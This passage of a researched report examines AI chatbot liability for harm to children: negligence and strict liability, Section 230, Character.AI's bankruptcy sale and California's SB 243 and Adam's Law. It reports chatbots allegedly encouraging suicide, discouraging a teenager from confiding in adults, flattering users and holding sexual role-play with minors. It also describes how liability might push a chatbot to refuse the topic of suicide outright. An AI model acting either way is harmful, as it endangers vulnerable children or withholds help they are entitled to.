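The 10% figure is invented, and too few cases have finished to estimate the real one. The real figure depends on every step between an injury and a payment, starting with whether the family learns about the conversations. Most of the young advice-seekers in the later McBain survey had told nobody about theirs.

In a negligence case, the family must prove that the company's carelessness caused the injury, which is harder than proving that the chatbot did. Adam Raine's parents, for example, would have to show both that OpenAI tested GPT-4o too briefly and that this caused his death. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that developers should be strictly liable because this link is so hard to prove with opaque AI models.

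Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the causation requirement when the carelessness is clear. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a crewman who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. No one could show that a search would have saved the man, but the court made the defendant pay full damages. In failure-to-warn cases, judges often presume that people would have heeded a proper warning. These precedents would help families, but judges may hesitate to extend them to suicide, where courts have traditionally been stricter about causation.

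According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, and negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Judge Conway's ruling in the Garcia case on whether a chatbot is a product was a federal judge's reading of Florida law. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, has drafted a model state law, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026). Its proposed findings include that inconsistent rulings deprive developers of clear incentives to prevent harm.

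Much of product liability has moved closer to negligence, so it matters less whether a chatbot counts as a product or a service. Under the Third Restatement, an influential 1998 guide for judges, courts should decide design-defect claims by weighing a product's risks against its usefulness, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains. In some cases, California still allows a stricter test, based on whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines rely on that test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They also sue for negligence, so they would still have a case if the court decided that ChatGPT is a service.

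Negligence law requires people to avoid causing purely emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, and this gap is especially important for children. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that carelessly releases a model that foreseeably has highly sexualised conversations with an underage user, who suffers severe distress. He concludes that the developer would not be liable under existing negligence law. Sexual conversations with minors are among the best-documented failures of these products, yet the amount developers can expect to pay for them in negligence could be close to zero. Ramakrishnan wants judges to close the gap by requiring developers to take care not to release models that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

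When a company settles in secret, it pays, but the evidence and the amount stay hidden, so the next family has to fight for the same documents again. That can take a long time. In papers filed in the coordinated *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) in the Superior Court of California, the plaintiffs' lawyers predicted that the two sides would have to search "terabytes" of data. Some cases may move faster. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause a suit over an adult's death because there was a similar case in state court, and the judge refused in April 2026, Courthouse News reported.

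A company that tests its chatbot can show a jury that it was careful. But the results can also help a family prove that the chatbot was dangerous and that the company knew, which could expose the company to punitive damages, an extra award meant to punish. In the worked example, if a company found the danger in testing and launched anyway, the test records might raise the families' chances of winning from 10% to 60% and the company's expected payment from $5 million to $30 million. A company that would launch whatever the tests found therefore has a financial reason not to test.

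Ramakrishnan calls this incentive perverse because society depends on AI developers to discover what their models do. Drug and car makers have the same incentive, but regulators can demand information from them. In the Garcia case, Google employees' early warnings about chatbots helped the claim against Google survive the motion to dismiss. If companies conclude from such cases that written warnings are legally risky, their employees may write fewer.

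Strict liability would not remove the problem, because evidence of recklessness would still tend to increase damages. A company that stays ignorant of a danger can also still be liable, because negligence and failure-to-warn claims cover dangers it should have known about.

### What courts have held on Section 230

Section 230 could defeat many of these claims at once, but only if courts treat a chatbot's words as someone else's content.

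No court had settled by August 2026 whether the immunity covers AI-generated output. That month, Crowell & Moring, a law firm advising online platforms, called it "an issue of first impression", meaning one that courts have not yet decided, in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). In February, the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, by a lawyer on the opposite side whose firm represents a man suing Google over a chatbot's statements, had also said that no court had explicitly extended the immunity to such output.

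Some summaries go further than the rulings. In August 2025 the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, wrote that the Section 230 defence "does not apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases". It cited an email from Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who made the reasonable argument that OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT's output, but this is not a ruling. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote that the Garcia court declined to resolve defences based on treating the companies as publishers. This could suggest that Judge Conway had considered Section 230, but Character.AI did not use that defence, according to Fortune (2025).

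Courts have decided several related questions.

- In 2024 a federal judge in California held that X does not lose its protection by using AI to moderate users' posts.
- In two suits against Meta over advertisements, judges of the same court held that a company may lose protection if its AI tools contribute enough to the content. The more recent ruling, *Bouck v. Meta*, came in March 2026. The judge assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and made no factual findings, as Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out.
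- In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok when its algorithm recommended a video of a dangerous challenge to a child.
- In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations by Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. She applied ordinary defamation rules and left the new questions about AI for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).
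- On August 10, 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in social media cases that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not give companies immunity from being sued.

The last ruling may raise chatbot companies' costs even if they eventually win on Section 230. Mike Masnick, writing for the technology site Techdirt, objects in Masnick and Beadon's *section 230* that the law's main benefit was to end weak lawsuits early. Longer cases bring higher legal bills and may force companies to hand over more internal documents. However, the ruling does not bind California's state courts, where the Raines and Emma's parents sued.

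Plaintiffs have the better argument that Section 230 does not cover a chatbot's own replies. When ChatGPT answers a suicidal teenager, no other user wrote the answer. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it would not be a defence for content that ChatGPT creates, Reason reported. The law professor Eugene Volokh noted that if chatbot companies were immune, people libelled by a chatbot would have nobody to sue. Social media companies can argue that the harmful content came from someone else. In Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, for example, Meta argues that a young woman was addicted to other people's posts and not to its platform.

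A chatbot company's Section 230 defence is strongest when the output stays close to material from others. Character.AI could point to the users who wrote its characters' descriptions, and Google could point to the web pages that AI Mode summarises. Neither argument would easily cover advice that the model composed for a particular child. But one data-privacy lawyer told Fortune that he expects courts to extend Section 230 as far as they can. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reports that OpenAI has invoked Section 230 against the Raines, so their case could produce one of the first direct rulings.

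### How other rules would change the sum

Liability applies only after someone is hurt, but some other rules impose a cost before release. The table applies five rules to the startup with $50 million. The 25% and 90% are invented, like the other figures.

| Rule | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | At a 10% chance of success, the company expects to pay $5 million | Families must prove carelessness |
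| Strict liability | If the chance rises to 25%, it expects to pay $12.5 million | It still cannot pay more than $50 million |
| Fines for skipping tests | A 90% chance of a $50 million fine costs it $45 million | A regulator must detect the violation, and families receive nothing |
| Compulsory insurance | It pays a premium of at least $20 million before release | Insurers have little data for setting the price |
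| Approval before release | It cannot earn the $40 million until the product passes | Safe products are also delayed |

Fines can work even against a fairly poor company, because it is much easier for a regulator to establish whether the company tested its product than for a family to establish why a child died. The regulator also does not have to wait for an injury.

An insurer can pay out much more than the company could, so the premium reflects the full $200 million of harm. In the example, a $20 million premium still wouldn't stop the release. If claims had a 60% chance of success, the premium would be at least $120 million, and the startup could not afford to launch. An insurer might charge less if the company tested first. But nobody has measured how often chatbots seriously harm children, and Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that insurers were increasingly interested in excluding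 AI risks from their policies.

**Strict liability and bankruptcy.** Strict liability seems the obvious remedy for weak incentives, but Ramakrishnan shows that it can encourage less care than negligence when the harm exceeds the company's assets. He imagines a developer with $5 billion that might cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. An advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Under strict liability, the developer loses its $5 billion whenever the harm occurs, so its expected costs are:

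Basic: $10 million + 1% × $5 billion = $60 million

Advanced: $50 million + 0.5% × $5 billion = $75 million

Comprehensive: $200 million + 0.1% × $5 billion = $205 million

The developer chooses the basic programme, although the advanced one would prevent a further $1 billion of expected harm for only $40 million more. Under negligence, a court might decide that the advanced programme was reasonable care. A developer that adopted it would then owe no damages and pay only the programme's $50 million cost, making it the cheapest choice.

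By the same arithmetic, a negligence rule would not persuade the developer to buy the comprehensive programme. It would have to spend $200 million for complete protection from lawsuits, but would expect to lose only $100 million with no safety programme at all. Neither rule makes a company take full account of harm it could never pay for. The figures describe a catastrophe, but a startup with $5 million that might cause $200 million of harm would face the same choices at a thousandth of the scale.

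The Center for Humane Technology's framework, first released in 2024, combines several of these rules. It would classify "inherently dangerous" AI as a product and treat its developer as the manufacturer. Injured people could sue, and the government could seek penalties. The group calls this a product-liability approach, but it does not propose liability without fault. A court would ask whether the likelihood and seriousness of the harm, as they stood at the time of release, outweighed the burden of a safer design and any loss of usefulness.

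The framework would also reward companies for testing. If a developer tested its system to a recognised standard, reduced the risks it found and published the results, the court would presume that it had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have to prove otherwise. This would partly answer the worry that testing only creates evidence for plaintiffs. It would also strengthen the incentive to be careful by widening the gap between what careless and careful companies expect to pay.

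The proposal has gaps in how it protects children. It covers the most capable general models and a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, health care and elections, but the list does not include companionship. A startup that ran a companion app on a smaller model might therefore not be covered. The proposal also would not help a family collect from a company with no money. The group has also taken a side in the lawsuits. In *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, the Center for Humane Technology welcomed the Garcia ruling in a joint statement with one of Garcia's lawyers.

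*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteer for safety checks. Certified developers would be protected from claims over customers' misuse of their models. For families, much would depend on how "misuse" is defined, since OpenAI used that word for Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT. If the protection covered cases where a suicidal teenager got around a safeguard, it could remove developers' incentive to strengthen that safeguard.

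*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) also considers no-fault compensation, which would pay injured people quickly without deciding who was to blame. This would help families who cannot wait years for a trial. But it would do little to discourage hasty releases unless companies with worse records had to pay more into the compensation fund.

Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule is enough and that the government or neutral experts must check how developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is harmed. For medicines, the United States already combines advance checks with liability. The Food and Drug Administration reviews a drug before sale, and patients can sue afterwards, as Lawfare explains. Ramakrishnan would keep lawsuits as a backstop because AI companies employ most of the leading experts, so a regulator might lack the skill to challenge the companies or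 might come under their influence.

### The case against heavier liability

Negligence law may already provide some of the deterrence that reformers want. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Calo says that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful, but that negligence can push companies towards stronger testing, much as it has in computer security. OpenAI's response to the Raines gives this view some support. The company told the court that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. A company that expects to make this defence has a reason to run such tests, but also to choose tests that its model will pass.

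Judges could strengthen negligence law without new legislation. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the car's software. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for chatbots. If a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, the jury could infer without further proof that the developer had been careless. He also disputes Weil's claim that negligence law cannot cover the decision to release a dangerous model. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

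Bad publicity can cost a company more than a court award. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the payments do. Those studies date from 1983 and 1993, and one concerned criminal fraud, so they may not apply to chatbots. In the worked example, the startup would wait if it expected to lose more than $35 million in business from the scandal, even if the families had only a 10% chance of winning. Bad publicity may deter a startup less than Google or Meta, which have famous names to protect, because a startup may fear obscurity more. Secret settlements also limit reputational damage by keeping the most embarrassing documents from the public.

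**Lost benefits.** Delay also has victims, since people cannot use a helpful product that a company has not released. Suppose six months of earlier access to the startup's chatbot is worth $250 million to its users, beyond what they pay for it. Early release would then do more good than harm:

$40 million + $250 million − $200 million = $90 million

A company that expected to pay $120 million in damages would still hold the product back. This is Ramakrishnan's main reason for preferring negligence, which lets a court count the benefits to other people that strict liability ignores. Weil would have the government subsidise useful AI to make up for those ignored benefits, but Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a company's reasons for blocking a particular kind of answer. If a company had to pay whenever a conversation about suicide ended badly, it might make its chatbot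 refuse the subject altogether, even with a teenager who would have taken its advice to call a crisis line. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* supports liability but raises a similar concern about medical advice, because chatbots have saved lives by telling people to go to the emergency room.

This objection is much weaker for the conduct that the lawsuits describe. Sexual role-play with a 13-year-old has no benefit worth protecting, and a company can prevent it without withholding homework help. The objection is stronger for emotional support, which most young users in the McBain survey found at least somewhat helpful. A badly designed rule in that area could leave some children worse off.

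Ramakrishnan also cites research that credits the revival of the vaccine market to a law shielding vaccine makers from liability. But regulators must approve vaccines before sale, and a public programme compensates people injured by vaccines. Giving chatbot companies the same shield without those safeguards would be much riskier.

**General-purpose tools.** Andrew Ng, an AI researcher quoted by The Argument, compares AI to an electric motor, which can go in a blender or a bomb. He thinks governments should regulate the blender. Character.AI and the ChatGPT app are finished consumer products, like the blender, so his reasoning supports regulating them. The motor comparison works better for a company that supplies a model to a toymaker, although that company can often see how the toymaker uses the model.

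*We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that judges may lack the technical knowledge to set good standards, and that dozens of different state laws would burden small companies most. That burden could leave the market to a few large companies. But small companies are also the least able to pay for the harm they cause (the judgment-proof problem), so liability already gives them the weakest incentive to be careful, and exempting them would weaken it further.

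### Whether lawsuits led to safeguards

Character.AI and OpenAI both added major protections for children after families sued, but regulators and journalists were also pressing them. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update, and Meta placed its first limits on its assistant for teen accounts, without a lawsuit over those features. To show that lawsuits caused companies to add protections, a researcher would need internal messages about why the companies acted, or a comparison with similar companies that nobody had sued.

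Even if the lawsuits caused the changes, the changes protected only later users. The companies had not added these protections before launch, despite the risk of being sued.

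## Character.AI's money, from the Google deal to bankruptcy

If a startup has run out of money by the time families sue, the people who gained from an early release may never pay for the harm. Character.AI is the best real case for checking this, because its bankruptcy made its costs, its revenue and the price of its remaining assets public in court filings.

In March 2023, about half a year after the site opened to the public, investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a group that invested $150 million, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). The company had no revenue, as Harrison Dupré notes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The investors were paying for its fast-growing audience and its founders' reputations, so releasing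 the app early had made the company valuable well before the app earned anything.

### What Google paid for

A year later, bigger rivals were competing for the same users. Character.AI considered deals with Google and Meta, as Huang reported in *Character, a Chatbot Pioneer, Mulls Deals With Rivals Google and Meta*. In August 2024 it chose Google, which paid $2.7 billion, licensed the startup's technology, and hired Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and dozens of their colleagues. Shazeer has since moved to OpenAI.

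If Google had bought Character.AI's shares, the company's debts and lawsuits would have come with it, including lawsuits not yet filed. A buyer can usually confine such losses to a subsidiary, but it rarely lets a business go bankrupt after paying billions for it. Under the licensing deal, Google got the right to use the technology and hired the people who knew how to build it. Character.AI remained a separate company and kept the app, its users and the responsibility for any harm the app had done to them.

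Most of the money seems to have gone to shareholders. Press reports at the time said the deal bought out investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. At that valuation, those who invested in March 2023 got back about two and a half times their money in 17 months. The Wall Street Journal reported that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from his stake. The company kept some money to keep operating but has not said publicly how much. A tenth of the $2.7 billion would have covered losses of $9 million a month for two and a half years.

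Juliana Peralta and Sewell Setzer had both died before the deal, and Megan Garcia sued about two months after it. The people who gained most from the app had taken their money out before the first of these families sued. Nothing public shows that anyone arranged the deal to get money out ahead of lawsuits. Google wanted Shazeer back while AI companies were competing fiercely for researchers. The deal also didn't keep Google out of court, since Garcia named it as a defendant and it joined the settlement.

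Creditors of a bankrupt company can sometimes recover money that shareholders took out earlier, usually by showing that the company received too little in return and could not pay its debts afterwards. Federal bankruptcy law covers transfers made in the two years before the filing. The August 2024 deal happened about two months too early for that, but state laws generally allow four years. Such a claim would be weaker because the company survived for two more years after the deal.

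### Why the app lost money

Chief executive Colin Adams described the company's finances in a sworn declaration to the bankruptcy court. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises the figures that 404 Media took from the declaration. In 2024 the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing. Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, and total revenue, including advertisements, peaked at $5.3 million.

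Character.AI's chatbots had to compute every reply afresh, so the company's costs rose with every conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out. A social network spends very little to show a teenager another hour of videos, but a user who talked to a character for two hours a day without paying was expensive to serve. Heavy use helped Character.AI attract investors in 2023, but the company lost money on that use every month, which complicates the idea that it profited from children's long conversations.

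After its founders left, Character.AI stopped developing its own large models and adapted open-weight ones, which their makers publish for others to run. It also moved to cheaper computing hardware and cut staff. It added advertisements to the app in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Computing costs fell to $10 million a month in 2025 and fell further in 2026, but in August 2026 the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

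### How far the lawsuits caused the failure

Adams blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company also told the court that legal costs had contributed to its failure but that the business would have been unsustainable without them, Koebler reports. Its figures for January to August 2026 support this:

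Computing: $56.1 million ÷ 8 ≈ $7.0 million a month

Salaries and benefits: $19.7 million ÷ 8 ≈ $2.5 million a month

These two costs come to $9.5 million a month. Even if revenue had stayed at its peak of $5.3 million a month, the company would have lost more than $4 million a month before any legal costs. With total losses of $8 million to $9 million a month, all other costs, including the direct costs of the lawsuits, can have been at most about $5 million a month, and less if revenue was below its peak.

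The lawsuits may have done more damage by scaring off anyone who could have rescued the company. OpenAI and Anthropic also have enormous computing bills, but Koebler points out that they have repeatedly raised new money, while Google and Meta can pay for chatbots out of their advertising revenue. A bank that Character.AI hired in August 2025 approached about 28 potential buyers and investors and got one proposal, which the company could not use. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's later banker, Adam Dunayer, who told the court that those approached had admired the product and its users but found "the litigation and regulatory overhang" too great.

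Dunayer was trying to persuade the judge that a short auction would be enough, so he had a reason to stress how thoroughly the company had already searched. Buyers put off by the monthly losses might also have cited the lawsuits out of politeness. But once the company offered to sell its assets free of old claims, bidders appeared and more than doubled the opening cash offer for the app. The company needed a rescue because of its running costs, and the legal claims probably made one harder to find.

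Some effects of the lawsuits are harder to measure. When the company ended open-ended chat for minors, it presumably lost some subscribers and advertising revenue, but it also saved the computing costs of those conversations. It has not published figures for the losses or the savings.

### How the bankruptcy sale works

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company, so that the first plaintiff to collect cannot take everything. The pause does not normally protect other defendants, such as Google. A state can usually continue a case to enforce its safety laws, but it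 must wait with the other creditors to collect money.

Character.AI chose to sell its assets under section 363 of the bankruptcy code. In such a sale, the company usually names an opening bidder (a "stalking horse") whose offer sets a minimum price. Others may then bid more at an auction, and a judge decides whether to approve the sale. The money goes to the company's creditors, who can include injured families and states.

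In September 2025 Disney demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters without permission. A year later Disney made the opening bid for part of the startup's assets, offering $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims that Character.AI could have brought against others. Disney paid $7.5 million in advance and took on most of the staff, but it did not want the app or the users' chats. Like Google, it acquired technology and people and left the consumer business behind.

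On November 14 Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the rest. The LLC had been formed in Delaware the day before, according to Rijo's *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026). It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take over certain debts. Character.AI tried to keep the backer's name secret, but the judge, Brendan Shannon, made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, Harrison Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

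The Character.AI team announced the auction result on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney won its licence and claims for $20 million. By December 5 the court had not approved either sale. Judge Shannon was due to hear objections on December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete the sales around December 31.

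### The dispute over children's data

The attorneys general who wrote to the court on October 14 wanted any buyer to accept conditions that included age checks that do not rely on a birth date the user types in, limits on open-ended chat for minors, and the removal of characters posing as doctors or therapists. They also wanted users to be able to delete their data before a sale. Bot Mutiny reported that the states had been negotiating with Character.AI over such measures before the bankruptcy but had not reached an agreement.

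In November the company filed a model contract for bidders that contained none of the states' conditions. Under the model contract, investigations by attorneys general would not count as a serious change in the business, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). The final contract could differ, and the judge could add conditions when he rules on the sale.

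By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. The company has since said it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18, or the data connected with them, to Smirks and Pangs. This answers much of the objection about the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors. It does not cover children who registered as adults, and the states believe many did.

Deleting a child's chats also does not remove what a model learned from them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wants the court to pause the sale of the models until it knows how the company built them. The Federal Trade Commission obtained a stronger remedy in 2022, an order requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models it had built with data collected from children under 13. If Judge Shannon required the same here, he would remove a benefit that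 Character.AI may have gained from children's conversations, but the buyer would pay less, leaving less for creditors, including injured families.

### Whether families can still collect

Character.AI has asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as the law allows, according to the Character.AI team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, a family whose child the app harmed before the sale probably could not sue the new owner for that harm. In 2003 the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Delaware's bankruptcy judges held that the buyer of the airline TWA's assets took them free of employees' discrimination claims. Smirks and Pangs has agreed to assume some of Character.AI's liabilities, but the public descriptions of its bid mention unpaid contract costs, not injury claims.

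The protection does not cover harm the new owner causes by its own conduct after the sale. A family that never received proper notice may also have an argument against it. In 2016 another federal appeals court allowed people with claims over faulty ignition switches to sue the new General Motors, because the old company had not told them about the defect before its bankruptcy sale. This could matter for parents who have not yet found their child's conversations, because they cannot object in November to losing a claim they don't yet know they have.

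Families had some voice in the proceedings. A minor identified as A.D. filed a statement through a guardian in October. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company also dropped a clause from the sale rules that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent. The judge otherwise overruled the states' objections to those rules.

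Families can still claim against the bankrupt company, which will hold the money from the sale. Bankruptcy law ranks creditors in groups, and each group must generally be paid in full before the next receives anything. Lenders with a right to particular assets come first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy itself and certain wages and taxes. Injury claims normally come next, alongside unpaid suppliers and other ordinary unsecured creditors, and shareholders come last. Kentucky and Pennsylvania were already on the company's list of its 20 largest unsecured creditors. A supplier can prove its claim with an invoice, but a family may need a settlement or a trial in a federal district court to establish what it is owed.

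At that rank, a family with a proven claim of $5 million could receive about $1.5 million, by a rough calculation. The two winning bids include $44.7 million in cash, but Disney had already paid $7.5 million of it before the bankruptcy, which leaves $37.2 million. If the company lost $8 million a month from the filing until the end of December, it would use up about $21 million, leaving about $16 million for more than $50 million of debt, or roughly 30 cents for each dollar.

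The real share could be larger, because Disney's hiring has presumably cut the wage bill and the buyer will take over some debts. It could be much smaller, because the calculation leaves out bankruptcy lawyers' fees and any secured lenders who would be paid first. Every further successful claim would reduce everyone's share. Liability insurance, if the company has any that covers these injuries, could pay families separately.

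### What the case shows about firms that cannot pay

The bids for all of Character.AI come to about $52 million, close to the $50 million that the startup in the earlier worked example had. A family that sues now can prove its whole case and still collect only part of what a jury would award. It can't collect most of the $2.7 billion that the company's technology and staff were worth to Google in 2024.

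The case is much weaker evidence that early plaintiffs go unpaid. Garcia and the families in the four other cases settled nine months before the bankruptcy, and the court dismissed Garcia's case in October 2026, Jones reports. The settlement terms remain secret, but a dismissal after a settlement usually means that the parties have carried out the main terms. Google was also a defendant and could have paid any plausible award many times over. If Google paid most of the settlement, its presence in the case protected those families from Character.AI's lack of money.

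Later families may not have that protection. Judge Conway let Garcia sue Google partly because Garcia alleged that the original model began there. After the founders left, Character.AI turned to open models from Meta, DeepSeek and others, according to Sacra's *Character.AI Loses Proprietary Model Control*. A child harmed in 2026 may have been talking to a character that ran on one of those models, which would make it harder for the parents to treat Google as the maker of a component. They could try to sue the model's developer, but it would have had far less contact with Character.AI than Google did.

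Investors who back the next companion app can see that Character.AI's 2023 backers made a large profit on a product that never covered its costs, and that they had their money before the first family sued. That incentive exists whatever the founders were thinking. The bankruptcy doesn't show that they released the app early because they expected never to pay for the harm. Shazeer's published remarks about launching fast don't mention lawsuits, and the company spent far more on computing than it could earn, a common way for startups to fail, so it could have gone bankrupt without harming anyone.

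## Laws and verdicts that change what a harmful release costs

Lawmakers can make a hasty release less attractive by raising what a company owes for each child it harms, fining companies that skip safety work even if nobody gets hurt, or limiting what companies can earn from children's conversations. By December 2026, California had passed laws that do all three, though most of the duties had not yet taken effect. Congress was considering similar bills but had enacted none.

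### California's first companion chatbot law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 on October 13, 2025. Most of it took effect on January 1, 2026, and companies must start sending annual reports to the state on July 1, 2027, according to *California SB 243*, a guide by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer. Anyone who offers a companion chatbot in California must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and for referring suicidal users to a crisis service. For child users, the company must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break every three hours and keep the chatbot from engaging in sexual conduct, according to *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, by the digital-rights group Public Knowledge.

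The California Legislature let anyone injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The minimum hardly matters after a death, when actual damages would be far higher, but it could matter a great deal to a child who had sexual conversations with a chatbot for months and whose injury is hard to value in dollars. If a court counted 300 such conversations as 300 violations, the minimum would be $300,000.

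The law has two weaknesses. A company can meet the requirement to maintain a protocol even if the protocol often fails. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, so a family in the Raines' position might struggle to show a violation. The duties towards children apply only when the company knows the user is a minor, which gives it a reason not to find out.

It is also unclear whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns. The legal definition depends largely on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs, and ChatGPT plainly can for some users. Emma's parents are using the law against Google over a search feature, which will be a harder test of the definition.

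### From a vetoed ban to Adam's Law

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025). It would have banned companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of having sexually explicit interactions with them. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, Newsday reported, and a harmed child could have sued for actual damages, according to the bill tracker Legilist. Newsom thought the bill could end up keeping minors away from AI altogether.

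His criticism of AB 1064's wording had some merit. A chatbot generates words according to probabilities, so a company can make a terrible reply rare but can hardly prove that one is unforeseeable. Even the best model in Mock and colleagues' test failed some of the safety criteria. Many companies would probably have responded to the bill by excluding children. Its supporters might have welcomed that for companion apps, but the bill's definition could also have covered general-purpose chatbots that help with homework.

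Its main successor, SB 1119, replaces the flat prohibition with a duty to take "reasonable measures". Newsom signed the bill, officially called Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text, which covers much of the conduct the families describe. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, as Sewell Setzer's did, or from discouraging a child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Adam. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent attempts to diagnose a child's mental health, which are central to Emma's case, and excessive flattery.

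By default, a child will be able to chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Push notifications and most forms of memory between conversations will be off. Only a parent can change these settings. If the company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either connect the child directly to a crisis line or notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless notifying the parent would endanger the child.

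The part of Adam's Law that matters most for early release requires a company to assess and document the risks to children before it offers a new or "substantially modified" chatbot, and to take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 would probably have counted as a substantial modification, because the definition includes any update that materially changes how a chatbot performs. OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy then, but the law would have required it to evaluate severe and foreseeable psychological harm to children and record the result.

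Families can sue for actual damages if a company breaks the rules on crisis responses, default settings, notices or the chatbot's conduct, but not over a missing risk assessment. Although a child who claims only emotional harm must show serious distress, the right to sue still closes much of the gap Ramakrishnan identified in how negligence law treats emotional harm.

Only public prosecutors can penalise a company for skipping the assessment. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. If about 12% of the 2.1 million minors registered with Character.AI were in California, in line with the state's share of the US population, the maximum for one negligent violation affecting all of them would be:

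2.1 million × 12% ≈ 250,000 minors

250,000 × $5,000 = $1.25 billion

Many of those accounts are probably dormant, and a judge could set a much lower penalty. But the maximum is about 24 times the total that bidders offered for Character.AI in its bankruptcy. A penalty that large would worry Google or Meta, but a startup could not pay most of it.

The law also requires less of small companies where they may need the most supervision. Independent auditors must check a company's compliance, in most cases by January 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI took in $5.3 million in its best month, or about $64 million a year at that rate, so it would have been exempt from the audits but not the risk assessment.

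SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap in the timetable. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, and California laws normally take effect on the following January 1, but the replacement duties don't start until July. Unless another law fills the gap, in the first half of 2027 companies will have no statutory duty to remind children to take breaks. The general suicide protocol will still apply.

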